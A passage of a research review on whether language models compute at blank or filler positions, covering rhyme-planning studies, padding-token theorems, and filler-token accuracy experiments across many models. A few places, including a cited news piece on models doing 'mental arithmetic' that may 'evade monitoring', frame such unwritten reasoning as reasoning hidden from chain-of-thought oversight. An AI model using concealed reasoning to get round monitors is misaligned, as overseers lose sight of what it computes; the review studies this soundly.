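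Despite a correlation across thousands of features, a few of them could still prepare specific words. Researchers have looked for such features in text where a distant word is obviously constrained.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

The best-known case is Anthropic's 2025 study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. The first line ends in "grab it", and the model's second line ends in "rabbit". The model could choose the rhyme before writing the second line, or only on reaching the end of it. The researchers traced the output back through an attribution graph (a map of which features influence which) and found features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

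They then suppressed these features and added one for "green" from another poem. Jacopin (2026) re-examines the experiment in *Planning or Improvisation?* and stresses that the intervention changed the final word only when it was made at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. The words in between also changed to lead up to the new ending.

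This is strong causal evidence that the model can use a word represented at the line break to shape a whole line. But injecting a word doesn't show how often the model represents one there on its own, and the researchers found such features in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other poems, the model may not have planned a word, or the researchers' tool may have missed it.

A model can plan a future word without pre-caching. Hanna and Ameisen distinguish forward planning, where a representation of a future word causes the model to write it later, from backward planning, where the representation also shapes the words leading up to that word. Given the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is", Qwen3-14B continues with "an", partly because of features for "accountant" at the last position. Suppressing these features made the model worse at choosing "an". Here the future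 word helps to predict the next token, so the model could learn to plan it from the loss at that position alone. The same may be true of "rabbit" if it helps the model choose the first words of the line it ends. Backward planning of this kind is compatible with a myopia gap of zero.

### Rhymes in open models

Longer plans were harder to find in open models. Hanna and Ameisen altered the rhyme features at the end of the first line in Qwen3 models. The two largest, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, whereas they normally rhymed up to about 60% of the time. The models carried the rhyme forward but seldom chose earlier words to lead up to it, since the altered lines led up to the new rhyme no better than the original lines did.

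Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic, concluding in *What's the plan?* that even models with 1 billion parameters plan. They studied 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In each, they took the average difference between activations for two rhyme families and added it at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break. This changed both the rhyme and the words before it. They also gave each model its own second lines without the first line or the final word, and every model restored the original rhyme family more often than chance.

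What this kind of edit shows depends heavily on which token is edited. Changing the last word's representation from "sick" to "pain" changes what the second line has to rhyme with, so a model that attends to that word only when producing the rhyme would also switch. The restored rhymes are better evidence, but a shared topic could explain some of them. A first line that ends in "night" makes a second line about light more likely, whether or not the model selected "light" in advance.

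Ma and Rui therefore tested the last word of a line and the line break after it separately, in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. In the largest model of each family, probes could predict the coming rhyme much better from the line break than from the first word of the new line. They then patched in vectors from a poem with a different rhyme. Patching the line break had much effect only in Gemma-3-27B, where 63% of lines took the other poem's rhyme at the best layer. In all the others, including Llama-3.1-70B, it had almost no effect, and the model relied on the last word throughout. Probes alone would have wrongly suggested that several of these models plan the rhyme at the line break.

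Jacopin reached a similar result in four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Injecting a word's feature at the line break in four poems made Gemma 2 2B start the next line with that word in 703 of 720 samples, but it didn't redirect the rhyme. These features may have been the wrong kind, since Jacopin selected them for the words they directly promote. Jacopin also replaced the line break's entire vector, at every layer, with the vector from a poem identical except for the last word. The rhyme changed to match the other poem in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. The experiment could have detected a rate of about 1.4%, so a substantial plan at this model's line break is very unlikely. The result doesn't rule out such a plan in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Jacopin estimates to be 100 to 1,000 times larger.

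In Gemma-3-27B, the last word stops affecting the rhyme at around layer 30, where the line break starts to affect it. Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 move most of the information from the last word to the line break. Patching only what these heads move changed the rhyme in 57% of lines, while patching MLPs at the line break changed none. The comma just before the line break had no comparable role. The line break in this model seems only to pass on the sound of the last word, whereas the Anthropic researchers found that it already holds candidate words in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Ma and Rui used only five pairs of prompts, so the percentages are uncertain, but adding steering vectors at the same places gave the same pattern in the three largest models.

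## What blank positions can compute, and whether training teaches it

A row of dots between a question and its answer is an extreme case of the tokens discussed so far. The token after a dot is nearly always another dot, so predicting it takes almost no computation, and the rest of the computation at that position can be used for something else. But blank positions can help only with certain kinds of computation, and attempts to train models to use them have had mixed results.

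### More columns, but no more layers

By the reading rule, blank positions add room for parallel work but don't allow a longer chain of dependent steps. Suppose a model has 60 layers and 100 dots come before its answer. The dots add 100 columns of 60 layers each, or 6,000 more places where the model can compute, but a chain of dependent steps still can't pass through more than 60 layers.

Written tokens avoid this limit because the model feeds each one back into the bottom layer.

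| Tokens before the answer | Extra layer computations | Longest chain of dependent layers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60 |
| 100 dots | 6,000 | 60 |
| 100 written tokens | 6,000 | 6,060 |

The last figure consists of 60 layers to choose the first written token and 60 more at each of the 100 tokens. With a vocabulary of 128,000, each written token carries at most 17 bits back to the first layer. Dots carry no information back, even if the model writes them itself, as long as it would have written them regardless of what it had computed.

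Sixty layers may still be enough for a task that seems to need more steps. Adding up 100 numbers one at a time takes 99 additions, each after the first using the previous result. Adding them in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on, takes seven rounds, and blank positions could hold the partial sums. Other tasks may have no such shortcut. Complexity theory classifies problems partly by how far parallel work can shorten them, and researchers have used it to work out what extra computation blank tokens make possible.

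### What the theorems prove

This section compares transformers with Boolean circuits, which are networks of logic gates that turn a string of ones and zeros into a yes or no. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from input to output. A quantity is polynomial in the input length n if it grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. Precision is the number of bits the transformer uses for each number.

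| Class | Problems in the class | Transformer that can solve exactly these |
|---|---|---|
| AC⁰ | Solvable by circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size, with AND, OR and NOT gates | Fixed depth, constant precision, polynomially many blank tokens |
| TC⁰ | The same, with extra gates that check whether enough of their inputs are on | Fixed depth, precision that grows with log n, polynomially many blank tokens |
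| NC | Solvable by circuits of polynomial size whose depth grows as a power of log n | As for TC⁰, but repeating a block of layers a number of times that grows as a power of log n |
| P | Solvable by an ordinary program in polynomial time | Fixed depth, polynomially many written tokens |

Each class contains the one above it. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* that blank tokens let a fixed-depth transformer solve every problem in TC⁰. Earlier work had shown that blank tokens can't take such a transformer outside TC⁰.

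The proof uses each blank token to check one case. Suppose the question is whether any two of ten positions contain the same token. There are 100 ways to choose a first and a second position, so the construction uses 100 blanks. Each blank's position determines which pair it checks, and the blank retrieves the two tokens and compares them. Attention in later layers then combines the results. A question about three positions would need 1,000 blanks, and a question about k of n positions needs nᵏ. The number of layers depends on how deeply the question is nested, but not on n.

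These numbers grow quickly. For an input of 1,000 tokens and a question about three positions, the construction uses a billion blanks.

The proof also assumes an idealised form of attention, in which a head attends only to the highest-scoring position, or equally to several if they tie. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) shows that, with polynomially many blanks, ordinary softmax attention leads to the same classes, provided its sharpness can depend on the input length. Only precision and depth change the class, and widening the residual stream has no effect as long as each position has enough bits to tell the positions apart.

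None of this proves that the blanks are necessary, but London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, prove that they are for models with constant precision. They call blank tokens pause tokens. Circuits of some fixed polynomial size can simulate the transformer without pause tokens, and some problems in AC⁰ need larger circuits. This version of the proof allows a separately designed model for each input length. If a single simple procedure must generate all the models, the proof covers only models of a given depth and needs a number of pause tokens that grows faster than any polynomial.

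To simulate a circuit, London and Kanade assign one pause token to each gate and each wire, and use two transformer layers for each layer of the circuit. At that rate, a 60-layer model could simulate a circuit of depth 30. They also prove that, for any number of layers, there are problems that a model with that many layers can't solve even with polynomially many pause tokens, but that a deeper model with pause tokens can.

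Deciding whether a path connects two points in a network is probably outside TC⁰, if standard conjectures hold. If so, no polynomial number of dots would let a fixed-depth transformer solve this problem for networks of every size. But the theorems concern inputs that grow without limit, so a 60-layer model may well solve it for small networks, with or without dots. They also show only that suitable parameters exist, not that training will find them.

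### Finding three numbers that sum to zero

In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) tested whether a transformer can learn to use dots on a task chosen to suit them. In the task, 3SUM, the model receives a list of items, each a few digits long, and has to decide whether any three of them add up to zero in every digit, ignoring carries. For the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the answer is yes, because the first digits of 10, 73 and 27 add up to 10, as do their second digits, and 10 counts as zero without the carry.

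A list of 12 items contains 220 triples but only 66 pairs, and dots let the model work with pairs. At each dot, one layer can add up one pair, and the next layer can check whether the list contains the third item needed to bring the sum to zero. The answer position then checks whether any dot found a match. This takes three sequential steps, however long the list is.

The researchers trained small Llama models with four layers and 34 million parameters from scratch. For lists of six items, the models learned the task with or without dots. For lists of 12, models with dots reached 100% accuracy. Models without dots reached only 66%, which is close to guessing, even though they were trained for five times as many steps.

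To test whether the model was using the dots for computation, Pfau and colleagues took a model trained on lists of 14, froze everything except its last attention layer, and retrained that layer to answer with fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98% when 60% of them were available. On an easier version of the task, which a model can solve without dots, the retrained layer needed only 2% of them to reach 100%.

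In a second task, the model had to count the pairs in a list that add up to zero, but the list was in one of ten codes, and only the last input token identified the code. Because of the causal mask, the positions holding the list couldn't use that token to decode it. When the list was repeated after the token, the model got 93.6% right, compared with 78.7% without the repetition and 95.1% when it wrote out the decoded list. These are the best of five runs, and a repeated list isn't strictly blank. But the same limit applies whenever a question comes after a long document.

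### Why the models needed to see written sums

Half of the training examples for the successful 3SUM models listed the sums of all pairs, in a fixed order, in place of the dots. When Pfau and colleagues trained models on dots alone, with lists of length 14, accuracy stayed at about 71% in all three runs, no better than without dots.

The split of the training gradient in the previous section helps to explain this. The loss at a dot's own position teaches the model only to predict another dot, so the model has to learn any useful computation there from the loss at later positions or through shared parameters. In 3SUM, the later loss comes from a single true-or-false answer, which gives little indication of what any one dot should have computed. In examples with written sums, every position has its own target. The model uses the same parameters for both kinds of example, so it can presumably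 apply what it learned from the sums to the dots.

The written steps also had to be ones that could be done in parallel. Another experiment used examples closer to human reasoning, in which the second digits of a triple were checked only if the first digits added up to zero. Later steps then depended on earlier ones, which dots can't imitate. In eight of nine runs, models with dots did no better than models without them. The model from the ninth run scored above 95%, but it still scored 93% with a tenth of the dots, so it hardly used them. Pfau and colleagues see this as an obstacle for language models in general, since most of the reasoning in their training text also has steps that depend on earlier ones.

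### Padding zeros in multiplication

Wu and colleagues ran the padding experiment from the previous section to test whether work at blank positions depends on pre-caching. They used numbers of up to five digits and padded each with zeros to a length of five or ten. The lowest digit came first, so 73 padded to four places is "3 7 0 0". The model therefore processes the zeros after the second number when it has access to both numbers but before it starts to output the product.

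The longer padding improved accuracy with ordinary training, and the model got 99% of products of two five-digit numbers right. With myopic training, the longer padding reduced accuracy on these products from 39% to 5%. Wu and colleagues suggest that the extra zeros only made it harder for the myopic model to attend to the right digits. We would expect these opposite effects if the ordinary model had learned to prepare part of the product at the zeros, but the experiment doesn't show what it computed there.

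Unlike the 3SUM models, these models learned to benefit from padding without training on any intermediate results, possibly because a product has many digits, each with its own loss, and the lowest digits are easy to learn first.

### Pause tokens in pretraining and in fine-tuning

*Think Before You Speak* (Goyal et al., 2023) applied the idea to ordinary language tasks. According to London and Kanade, Goyal and colleagues pretrained a transformer with up to 50 pause tokens before its response, and it did better on benchmarks that included common-sense questions and grade-school mathematics. Aichberger and Hochreiter (2026) note in *Unlocking the Working Memory of Large Language Models for Latent Reasoning* that the gains came mainly when pause tokens were used in both pretraining and fine-tuning. If they are introduced only in fine-tuning, the model has already learned to work without them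 and has far fewer examples from which to learn to use them.

Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026), in *Thinking Without Words*, also found that adding pause tokens only in fine-tuning doesn't work. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, Qwen3-8B scored 78.6% after this fine-tuning, while the original model scored 82.4%. They found the same pattern in two other models and on two other benchmarks.

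In this comparison, the original model averaged 1,205 tokens per problem, so it evidently wrote out much of its working. The pause-token model averaged 142, of which up to 128 were pauses. The result shows that pauses are a poor replacement for written working, but it doesn't show that the model would have done equally well if it had given the same short answers without pauses.

### Memory blocks

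Newer methods give blank positions explicit targets during training, much as the written sums did in 3SUM. Aichberger and Hochreiter append "memory blocks" to the question, each consisting of two identical special tokens between an opening and a closing marker. The blocks are the same for every question, and the model processes them all in one pass, so they have the same depth limit as dots.

Training has two stages:

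1. After each block, the model has to predict the next written step of a worked solution. An attention mask hides the earlier written steps, so it can use only the question and the blocks so far. The weight on these predictions falls to zero over the stage, beginning with the earliest steps.
2. The written steps disappear, and the model has to predict the final answer after every block.

They trained on 386,000 grade-school problems and tested on GSM8K.

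| Model | Direct answer | Memory blocks | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 15.4% | 33.6% | 39.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 23.9% | 42.1% | 49.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.2% | 48.8% | 66.9% |

In the 1B model, the blocks close 72% of the gap between direct answers and written reasoning, and the answer begins after 16 milliseconds instead of 420. In the 3B model, they close only 41% of the gap, because written reasoning improves much more with model size than the blocks do.

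It is uncertain how much of this gain comes from computation at the blocks. The direct-answer models trained only on questions and answers, whereas the models with blocks also learned from worked solutions, which could have improved their computation at every position. After the second stage, the 1B model's accuracy stayed near 43% over a wide range of block numbers and sizes. If most of the gain came from computation at the blocks, adding more of them should have raised accuracy further. Some answers did change from one block to the next, and more were corrected than became wrong, so the later blocks did at least some computation.

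Aichberger and Hochreiter also show that training makes the vectors at the blocks differ between questions. This is weak evidence of computation, since attention could produce the same differences by copying information from the question. Running the trained model without blocks would be a more direct test.

### Tokens that are unreadable but not blank

Ramji and colleagues propose a method that is easy to confuse with filler. Their model writes a short sequence of tokens from a new vocabulary of 64 symbols that have no meaning at first. It chooses the symbols one at a time, and each can pass up to six bits back to the bottom layer, so the 60-layer limit on dots doesn't apply.

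In the first part of training, the symbols can attend to a written solution, but the answer can attend only to the question and the symbols, so any information from the solution must reach the answer through the activations at the symbol positions. The model is then trained to produce the symbols from the question alone. After three rounds of this, reinforcement learning rewards the symbol sequences that lead to good answers.

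On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B reached 90.8% with an average of 144 tokens per problem, counting both symbols and answer. The same model trained to reason in words reached 92.6% with 1,671 tokens. Shuffling the symbols before the model answered lowered accuracy by 7.8 points, so their identity or order matters, whereas shuffling true filler would change nothing. Reinforcement learning without the first part of training gave 82.0%, slightly below the original model, so here too the model needed to learn from written solutions first.

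### Rewarding answers that follow filler

In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tried to teach a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, to use filler without giving it targets for the filler positions. In their main experiment, the model wrote filler of its own choice, such as counting or lists of animals, followed by the product of two four-digit numbers, and was rewarded only if the product was right. The filler tokens received no direct credit, but the training signal from the answer could still reach the computation at their positions.

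Over 114 training steps, accuracy without examples in the prompt rose from 42.0% to 66.5%. After about 30 steps, the model wrote mostly colours, fruits and the NATO alphabet, but this brought almost no benefit. On 10,000 test problems, the trained model scored 73.62% with random numbers as filler and 73.19% with no filler, a difference well within chance. It scored 73.30% when it generated the random numbers itself.

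This large test covered only one kind of filler. In a comparison of several kinds after training, counting raised accuracy by 2.0 points and dots by 1.7. The NATO alphabet, one of the fillers the model used most during training, lowered it by 1.7. Differences of this size are hard to tell from noise unless the test is large. If the training taught the model to use filler, the effect is small and specific to certain tokens.

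Baherwani and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-235B on filler sequences from Claude Opus 4.5, whose accuracy rises with filler even without special training (the subject of the next section). They varied the kind of filler, whether the loss covered the filler or only the answer, and whether the examples included problems Claude had got wrong. In every version, Qwen's accuracy rose as much without filler as with it. They point out that whatever Claude computes over the filler tokens stays in its activations, so the text Qwen learned to imitate contains no trace of it.

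## Testing whether a model benefits from blank positions

Some recent models answer more questions correctly when blank tokens come before the answer, even though the researchers testing them did not train them for it. The evidence is a difference in accuracy, often of only a few percentage points, which could have causes other than computation at the blank positions.

### The procedure

Studies of this effect use much the same test:

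1. Suppress written reasoning. Researchers switch off the model's reasoning mode, tell it to give only the answer and, where the provider allows it, write the start of its reply ("Answer:") themselves, so that the answer has to come next.
2. Place a fixed filler sequence between the question and the answer, such as the numbers from 1 to 300. It is the same for every question, so it carries no information about any of them.
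3. Begin the prompt with solved examples, usually five or ten, that contain the same filler.
4. Ask the same questions with no filler anywhere in the prompt. The difference in accuracy is the uplift.
5. Repeat the comparison with other kinds and lengths of filler.

The test needs problems whose answers the model has not memorised. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, rejected several well-known sets of competition problems because Claude Opus 4.5 got 80% to 90% of them right without written steps, regardless of difficulty. A model working out the answers would do worse on harder problems.

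Filler lengths are hard to compare between studies. Counting from 1 to 100 took about 200 tokens in Baherwani and colleagues' tests, while other researchers measure length by counting the dots or numbers themselves. Even the prompt without filler contains a few blank positions, because labels such as "Answer:" come after the question. Uplift therefore measures the value of adding more blank positions to those few.

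### Comparing problem by problem

Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, asked DeepSeek V3 1,500 questions such as "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?" Without filler, it got 21.1% right. With counting as filler, 135 questions (9%) went from wrong to right and, judging by the reported p-value of 0.0005, about 83 went from right to wrong. The net gain was therefore about 52 questions, or 3.5 percentage points.

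If we treat the two runs as unrelated samples, the difference between two scores of this size, each based on 1,500 questions, has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The gain is 2.3 times that, so chance alone would produce a difference this large about 2% of the time.

The researchers instead used McNemar's test, which considers only the 218 questions whose result changed. If filler made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to change in either direction, so we would expect 109 to change each way, with a standard deviation of 7.4. The observed 135 is 3.5 standard deviations above that, and a gap this large happens by chance about once in 2,000 attempts. Most questions are either too hard for the model in both runs or easy enough in both, and pairing the runs keeps their difficulty from adding noise to the comparison.

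The answers to some of the 135 questions would have changed between runs even without filler, so the net figure is the better estimate of filler's benefit.

### From no benefit to a small one

The first tests on commercial models found almost no benefit from blank positions. According to Brauer and colleagues, Lanham and colleagues showed in 2023 that these models gained nothing when periods replaced their chain of thought. Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found no benefit in GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or Claude 2 that year. GPT-4 gained about 10 points on grade-school word problems but showed no clear gain on three other mathematical tasks.

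Greenblatt returned to the question in December 2025 with 17 models and two sets of problems. One consists of generated arithmetic expressions with five to seven operations on numbers from −99 to 99. The other has 907 fairly easy competition problems, such as how many ways there are to handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs. GPT-4 gained nothing on either set, but Claude Opus 4.5 gained on both:

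| Filler counts up to | Competition problems | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| No filler | 45.2% | 46.8% |
| 30 | 49.0% | 56.5% |
| 100 | 50.5% | 58.7% |
| 300 | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 1,000 | 51.5% | 55.5% |
| 3,000 | 50.2% | not tested |

The gain from 45.2% to 51.0% is very unlikely to be chance (paired p ≈ 0.0000004). It is small compared with the gain from written reasoning, which lets Opus 4.5 solve 90.6% of the competition problems. Most of the filler's benefit comes from the first few dozen numbers, and very long filler starts to reduce accuracy.

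A reader suggested that the prompt might be encouraging the model to try harder, since it said the filler would give "extra space to process the problem". Greenblatt tested this on the competition problems. Accuracy was 50.4% when the prompt didn't explain the filler and 51.1% when the numbers were described as "distractor tokens". When the prompt mentioned filler but contained none, accuracy was 45.8%, about the same as the no-filler baseline. The wording therefore had almost no effect, at least in this model. The kind of filler also mattered little. Accuracy was 50% with dots and 51% with 300 words of lorem ipsum (meaningless Latin).

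Repeating the question worked about as well as filler for Opus 4.5, which solved 51.2% of the competition problems when given five copies. But a repeated question isn't blank and, like the repeated list in the previous section, it gives later columns access to the whole question. Repetition also helped some models more than filler did. GPT-5.2 rose from 25.0% to 33.3% on arithmetic with ten copies of the problem, but only to 26.2% with filler, a gain well within chance. Qwen3-235B gained 4.2 points on the competition problems from repetition and an insignificant 1.1 from filler. The similar gains in Opus 4.5 are therefore weak evidence that the two methods work the same way.

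To compare models of different ability, Greenblatt used Opus 4.5 to estimate how long each problem would take a strong high-school competitor. Once a model was good enough to benefit, repeating the problem let it handle problems that would take the competitor about 1.3 times as long. Filler tokens gave nearly the same improvement in the best models. By this measure, the benefit levels off as models become more able, although the measure relies on Opus 4.5's estimates.

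### Questions that chain two or three facts

Both sets of problems involve a lot of arithmetic, so filler may help only with arithmetic. Greenblatt's follow-up, *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026), tests recall instead. One two-step question asks who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of technetium. A three-step question asks for the flower of the Nth US state to join the union, where N is Alexander Pushkin's age at death. Always guessing the most common answer would be correct less than 5% of the time.

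| Model | Questions | No filler | Counting to 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Two steps | 46% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Three steps | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Two steps | 17% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Three steps | 5% | 7% |

Every model scored at or near chance on questions with four steps. This fits the depth limit described earlier, although the models may also fail at four lookups for other reasons. Filler improved scores on questions with two and three steps, so it can help with a sequential problem when the model has enough layers to solve it.

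The scores depend heavily on which facts the questions use. On two-step questions about a set of better-known facts, filler raised Opus 4's score from 31% to 52% but lowered Gemini 3 Pro's from 60% to 53%. The Gemini results are less certain because Google doesn't let users switch off the model's reasoning. Greenblatt started the reply for the model, limited it to 20 tokens, and counted any answer as wrong if the provider returned reasoning with it. Some reasoning might still have gone unreported, and Greenblatt put the chance that this greatly inflated the scores at a bit less than 10%.

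### Thirteen models

Baherwani and colleagues tested 13 models in July 2026 on similar arithmetic and on products of two four-digit numbers. They used 1,000 problems of each kind, with the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler. The table shows changes in percentage points, and asterisks mark models whose providers don't let researchers write the start of the reply.

| Model | Arithmetic, no filler | Change with filler | Multiplication, no filler | Change with filler |
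|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6* | 61.7% | +30.0 | 65.7% | +7.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | +11.2 | 71.8% | +10.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5% | +8.7 | 61.0% | +4.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | +10.7 | 96.0% | +1.0 |
| GPT-5.2* | 23.2% | +3.0 | 33.2% | −2.3 |
| GPT-5.5* | 99.8% | +0.1 | 98.5% | +1.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | −1.8 | 70.6% | +7.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4% | −0.6 | 92.0% | +3.1 |
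| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.9% | −2.9 | 99.3% | −0.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6% | +0.6 | 77.0% | +5.7 |
| GLM-4.7 | 12.4% | +0.2 | 31.5% | +4.3 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% | +1.5 | 42.2% | −3.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% | −1.3 | 69.6% | −0.4 |

Opus 4.5 gains 11.2 points on arithmetic, closely matching Greenblatt's result of 11.9. Several open models gain on multiplication but not on arithmetic. None of the losses is clearly more than chance. The largest is 3.0 points, and with 1,000 problems per score, an unpaired difference between two mid-range scores has to exceed about 4 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. A paired test might detect smaller effects, but it needs the results for individual problems.

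### Larger gains in open models

Some open models gain much more on tasks made of several easy steps. Brauer and colleagues used systems of equations in which the prompt defines five variables with nonsense names. One line might set bec to 50 and another set cad to 2·bec − 21, and the question might ask for 2·cad − 29. The steps give 100, 79, 158 and finally 129, which is the answer. Other variables are only distractions.

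| Task | Model | No filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a given number | DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 72% |
| Sum of two atomic numbers | DeepSeek V3 | 21.1% | 24.1% |
| Sum of two atomic numbers | Kimi K2 | 27.3% | 35.6% |
| Sum of two atomic numbers | Kimi K2.5 | 39% | 48% |
| A letter in the name of a capital or element | DeepSeek V3 | 61% | 70% |
| A letter in the name of a capital or element | Kimi K2 | 69% | 75% |
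| System of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 31.1% | 61.0% |
| System of equations | Kimi K2 (easier version) | 18.4% | 36.4% |
| System of equations | Kimi K2.5 | 31% | 46% |

The letter questions, such as one asking for the last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana, involve no sums. A gain on them therefore means that filler helps with more than arithmetic, which Greenblatt's mathematics results could not show. For the questions that add a given number to one fact, the researchers excluded facts that the model couldn't reliably recall when asked directly, so missing knowledge caused few of the errors that filler corrected.

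A model's uplift on one task is a poor guide to its uplift on another. On Greenblatt's arithmetic, DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose only from 16.7% to 18.0%, which could easily be chance, but it almost doubled on systems of equations. Kimi K2.5 gained 15 points on the equations and nothing on the arithmetic in the 13-model comparison. Not all large open models benefit this much. The 480-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gained 4 points on the letter questions and nothing on addition.

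### Filler that breaks the test

Filler can raise or lower accuracy depending on whether the prompt includes solved examples. Baherwani and colleagues tried 17 kinds of filler on four-digit multiplication with Qwen3-235B. At one of the lengths they tested, 13 of the 17 lowered accuracy without examples, but all 17 raised it with ten. The kinds that did the most harm without examples, such as random numbers and the digits of pi, were among the most helpful with them. Without examples, the model may be treating these numbers as part of the question. Testing only one kind of filler in one prompt could therefore have shown either a gain or a loss.

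With so many combinations, the best one will look good partly by luck, so the average gain across the 17 kinds (2.1 points with ten examples) is a safer figure than the highest gain.

A fall in accuracy doesn't always mean that the model computed the answer less well. Qwen3.5-397B, which the researchers ran on their own machines, got 90.6% of the products right with ten examples and no filler. With names of animals or fruits as filler, it got none right because it wrote very long outputs instead of short answers. The same happened with a mixed filler once animal names made up a quarter of it. Accuracy without filler can also depend on how a provider runs the model. Through an outside service, the model got 99.3% of the same problems right.

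Tasks that are too easy or too hard hide any effect. GPT-5.5 got 99.8% of the arithmetic problems right without filler, so those problems can't show whether filler helps it. Its multiplication score rose from 98.5% to 100% with filler, but it had little room to improve. Qwen3.5-397B got only about 1% of the arithmetic problems right on the researchers' machines, and none of the fillers changed that.

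Newer models make this problem worse because they can do much more without writing anything. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures this ability in 14 models up to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, reports UK AI Security Institute results for a more recent model, GPT-6 Astra. Without written working, it solved competition problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with at most about 6 minutes for the models tested before it. These measurements cover all unwritten reasoning and don't isolate what filler adds, but they suggest that a filler test on such a model needs much harder problems than four-digit products.

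### Answers that contain reasoning

Claude Opus 4.6's apparent 30-point gain on arithmetic is the largest in the 13-model comparison and probably the least reliable. Baherwani and colleagues couldn't start the model's reply for it, so it had to write the filler itself, and in about 90% of these outputs it also wrote out some reasoning. They discarded those outputs, which leaves mostly problems easy enough for the model to answer directly. Judging by the standard errors, the score with filler is based on about 80 of the 1,000 problems and the score without filler on about 400. These are different sets of problems, so the comparison is no longer paired.

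The researchers could measure this bias in Opus 4.5. In one set-up, 61% of its outputs contained reasoning, and it scored 67.4% after they discarded those outputs. It scored 57% and 58.3% in two set-ups that nearly eliminated written reasoning, so discarding outputs had raised its score by about 10 points. Opus 4.6's 7.1-point gain on multiplication is more credible, because its standard errors are consistent with nearly all the problems having been kept.

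Counting such outputs as wrong, as Greenblatt did for Gemini, creates the opposite bias. Gemini 3 Pro's arithmetic score fell from 53.2% to 31.8% with filler, although filler raised its score on competition problems by 7 points and repetition raised its arithmetic score by 15 points. Greenblatt notes that Gemini models return reasoning much more often with some lengths of filler. This could explain much of the fall, which would then be weak evidence about how well Gemini does arithmetic without writing out its reasoning.

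Models can benefit from filler that they write themselves, but those results need the same care. Brauer and colleagues report that Kimi K2.5 followed the instruction to write only filler in 71% of attempts at the systems of equations. In those attempts, its accuracy was 39.2% with 25 dots and 45.8% with 25 counting tokens, compared with 28.7% without filler. The gain from counting is similar to the 15-point gain when the researchers supplied the filler, so it probably isn't mainly the result of counting only the attempts that followed the instruction. Baherwani and colleagues found that Opus 4.5 gained 10.2 points on multiplication when it wrote the word "pause" repeatedly and 8.9 points when they wrote it for the model, a difference within chance.

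### What a gain says about the mechanism

Putting the filler before the question is a useful control. The prompt keeps the same length and tokens, but the causal mask prevents the filler positions from receiving any information about the question. On multiplication, Opus 4.5 gained 8.9 points from repetitions of "pause" after the question and 1.6 from the same repetitions before it. On arithmetic, it gained 6.7 points with the filler after the question and lost 1.6 with the filler before it. Brauer and colleagues also found no uplift from filler before the question. The benefit in these models therefore doesn't come from a longer prompt or the mere presence of unusual tokens.

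The obvious explanation is that the model works on the question at the blank positions and the last position reads the results. The model might do different parts of the problem at different positions, as in 3SUM, or attempt the same calculation several times and combine the attempts. We can't tell from accuracy scores which of these it does. Greenblatt initially described the effect as very basic "meta-cognition", because the model has to determine what to compute at the blank tokens, which give no indication of it, but later said the term was probably a poor choice.

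These results also don't show that useful computation happens at the blank positions. Filler after the question increases the distance between the question and the answer and changes what the last position attends to, and the control with filler before the question doesn't reproduce either change. If the extra positions were all that mattered, different fillers should help about equally. They roughly do in Opus 4.5 on the competition problems. In Qwen3-235B the benefit depends on the kind of filler, and in DeepSeek V3 scrambled counting or alphabet sequences did about 10 points worse than ordered ones on the one-fact questions. Some tokens could be interfering with the computation, or filler could be helping partly in some other way. Baherwani and colleagues found one case of the latter in Qwen3-235B, where a gain on multiplication without examples persisted even when they prevented the filler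 positions from attending to the question.

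## Reading what a model computes at blank positions

Activations over filler, such as a row of dots, might show what happens there, which accuracy scores can't. Brauer and colleagues recorded these activations and intervened on them in compressed copies of DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, which they ran on their own machines. They first checked that filler still helped these copies.

One question asks for the sum of the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, so the model has to retrieve 74 and 6 and add them. The prompt then continues with the label "Filler:", ten dots and the label "Answer:", and the next token should be 80.

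### From the question to the dots to the answer

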